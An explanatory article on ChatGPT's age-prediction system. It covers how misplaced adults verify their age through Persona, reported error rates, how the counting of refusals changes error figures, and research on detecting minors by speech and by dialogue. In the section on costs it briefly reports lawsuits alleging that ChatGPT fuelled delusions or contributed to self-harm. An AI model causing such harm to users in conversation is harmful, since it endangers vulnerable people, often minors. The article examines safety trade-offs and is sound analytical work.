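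Apart from the stated age, these signals are indirect. A 24-year-old who opens a new account, studies late at night and asks about algebra may look much like a 16-year-old. If the age estimate is uncertain or the information is incomplete, OpenAI applies the safer teen rules. The system therefore has three possible results (adult, minor and uncertain) but only two sets of rules.

People who use ChatGPT without logging in provide even less evidence of their age, because they have no account history. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it was unclear how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

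### What a misplaced adult has to do

Suppose a new prediction moves the 24-year-old from the adult version to the teen version. OpenAI emails her, and ChatGPT prompts her to verify her age. Her account settings show her age category but don't let her edit her date of birth. To leave the teen version, she has to verify her age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

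If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions, though this may take a short time. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on her account. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives her date of birth or estimated age, but not the image.

For this user, the process covers all five steps of a correction. The last step works especially well because a verified age permanently overrides anything the system infers later.

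Other adults may have more trouble confirming their age. In January, OpenAI promised that misplaced users would "always have a fast, simple way" to do so, but according to the November help page, verification is not available to every account. For a time, the phone apps displayed the option to people who couldn't use it. Adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Others, possibly including adults who were in the teen version from the start, have to check whether their account offers verification.

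A correction is also less secure if it comes from a new prediction instead of verification through Persona, because a later prediction can move the account back out of the adult version. The settings page doesn't offer verification to accounts already classed as adult, so some adults may be unable to prevent a mistake.

### How often the system is wrong

The *Wall Street Journal* found that ChatGPT's age prediction system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This is the only widely reported error rate. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

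The figure may be out of date. It emerged in early 2026, during a dispute over whether ChatGPT should offer erotic conversations to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI postponed that feature indefinitely in March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

There is no published rate for the opposite mistake, classing adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it happened to more than a few adult subscribers, but complaints can't show what share of adults it affects. Without that share, we can't tell much about the system's quality from the 12 percent figure, since classing everyone as a minor would reduce it to zero.

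Even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than teenage ones. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming more than a billion weekly users. The table assumes 900 million adults and 100 million teenagers, 88 million of whom the system places correctly. The rates in the first column are invented.

| Adults classed as minors | Adults in the teen version | Share of teen-version users who are adults |
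|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

The Institute's tests suggest that the system still misses some minors (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. Testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot's replies took this into account, but the accounts stayed in the adult segment.

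The test shows that the chatbot can use a fact in conversation while the system that assigns segments fails to act on it. It doesn't provide an error rate, because the testers were imitating teenagers on a few accounts, and their other signals may have looked adult. A week may also be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time.

### Counting the cases without an answer

An error rate also depends on how the evaluator counts cases where the system gives no answer. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 minors and 1,000 adults. It gives an answer for 800 people in each group and is wrong about 40 of them.

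| How the evaluator counts the other 200 in each group | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 5% | 5% |
| As minors | 4% | 24% |
| As adults | 24% | 4% |

OpenAI's default corresponds to the second row. It makes the system look better at protecting minors, and adults bear most of the errors.

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects in real tests. The researchers played recordings of children aged 5 to 11 to language models that accept audio and asked whether the speaker was over 13, so every "yes" was wrong. One OpenAI model, gpt-audio, refused to answer this question all 924 times. Its error rate is 0 percent if a product treats a refusal as "child" and 100 percent if it treats a refusal as "adult", and neither number shows whether the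 model can recognize a child's voice.

An older OpenAI model answered about a third of the time on a set of six-second clips, partly because many requests failed for technical reasons. It was wrong in 42.5 percent of the answers it gave. Counting the missing answers as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7 percent, and counting them as "adult" raises it to 80.1 percent.

Repeated checks cause a similar problem. Stewart and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 27 times about each of 28 children. It wrongly classed the speaker as over 13 in 6.1 percent of its answers, but it made this mistake at least once for 67.9 percent of the children. A child who can keep retrying an age check therefore has a good chance of passing.

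An adult whose age ChatGPT predicts repeatedly faces the opposite risk, being classed as a minor. If each monthly prediction had a 1 percent chance of making this mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 21 percent of adults would be put in the teen version at least once in two years. The share would be lower if the same people were misclassified repeatedly. A builder should therefore report how many adults the system has ever misclassified, as well as how many it misclassifies in a single check.

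Stewart and colleagues also tried counting a speaker as over 13 only if the model classified them as over 13 and separately estimated their age as at least 13. This reduced the error rate to below 3 percent in ten of twelve tests. But a stricter test for adulthood will probably reject more adults, and the study included no adult voices to measure this. The study also tested only speech, so its error rates don't apply to ChatGPT's system, which uses other signals.

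### Why the costs favour a protective default

About one in ten ChatGPT users is a teenager, so if the system has no other information about someone, there is roughly a 10 percent chance that they are a minor. Under the rule that compares expected harms, the teen version is the better choice if failing to protect a minor is more than nine times as harmful as restricting an adult.

A ratio of nine to one is plausible because the worst harms to a minor can be irreversible, while an adult placed in the teen version usually loses some answers and some time. Fowler notes that OpenAI faces at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. These allegations may not all concern minors, but they indicate how severe the harms could be.

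The two mistakes also differ in how likely the user is to correct them. An adult who runs into restrictions has a reason to verify their age, but a teenager with full access has little reason to report the mistake. OpenAI notifies the user and any linked parent about a week before an account leaves the teen version. A user who is still under 18 can verify their age to keep the protections, but a parent can't do it for them.

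However, the argument depends on how much the teen version protects minors. If a minor would suffer little extra harm in the adult version, there is less reason to put adults whose age is uncertain in the teen version.

The Institute tested accounts registered to teenagers before and after the August launch. The new version refused explicit sexual role play. But the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource. Parents received no alerts from new accounts, even after testers discussed self-harm for up to an hour. These results cast doubt on some of the protections, but they compare the old and new teen versions. To decide where to put users whose age is uncertain, OpenAI would need to compare the teen version with the adult one.

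It would also need to know how many more adults are restricted each time protection for minors improves. Suppose a stricter threshold reduced the share of minors classed as adults from 12 to 6 percent but raised the share of adults classed as minors from 5 to 10 percent. With 100 million minors and 900 million adults, it would protect 6 million more minors and restrict 45 million more adults. This would be worthwhile only if failing to protect a minor did more than 7.5 times as much harm as restricting an adult. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this calculation with real numbers, because the error rate for adults is not public.

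### What adults pay

An adult who wants to leave the teen version usually has to give personal information to another company. One user quoted by TechRadar called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription. Deleting the images within seven days reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, and it won't satisfy someone who objects to being asked for them at all.

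Verification is also harder for some adults than for others. A selfie shows how old a person looks, so a young-looking adult may need a valid identity document with their full name, date of birth and photograph. Someone who has no such document, or doesn't want to share one, can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions.

How much those restrictions matter depends on what the person uses ChatGPT for. They may make no difference to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but a novelist writing a violent scene could find ChatGPT much less useful. The teen version also has no advertisements, which benefits free users.

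### Adults who sound like teenagers

Conversation topics can help identify minors, but they can also mislead, because a parent may describe a child's exam or an adult may recall their school days. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a detector that must link each clue to the person speaking. They tested it on 1,665 artificial Chinese conversations, half written as if by minors. The adults included university students, people taking professional exams and young adults with worries similar to a teenager's.

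The detector found 90.4 percent of the minors, and 93.6 percent of the people it flagged were minors. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the adults. The same kind of language model, given only a direct instruction, wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the adults.

Half of the test conversations came from minors. If minors were about 10 percent of users, as on ChatGPT, and the error rates stayed the same, about 38 percent of the people flagged would be adults. The real share could be lower because the researchers chose difficult adult cases, or higher because real conversations may be less clear than artificial ones.

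When the evidence is insufficient, this detector classes the speaker as not a minor, the opposite of OpenAI's default. Zhang and colleagues stress that this result doesn't verify the speaker is an adult, and suggest that a working system could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy instead.

Human readers also struggled with the hardest cases. Fifty adults without special training each judged 40 conversations, most of them chosen to be difficult. They were right 72.6 percent of the time overall, but only 54.8 percent on the borderline conversations, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The borderline figure is uncertain because it is based on only five conversations.

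Zhang and colleagues say that a prediction of this kind should never be the only basis for a high-stakes automated action, and that people in uncertain or borderline cases should have access to human review and a way to correct or appeal the result. Their test suggests that a reviewer who sees only the conversation may do little better than chance, so an appeal has to let people supply new evidence. Persona lets adults do this if they are able and willing to show their face or a document. The help page gives an email address for others who want to object to how OpenAI uses their data to predict their age.
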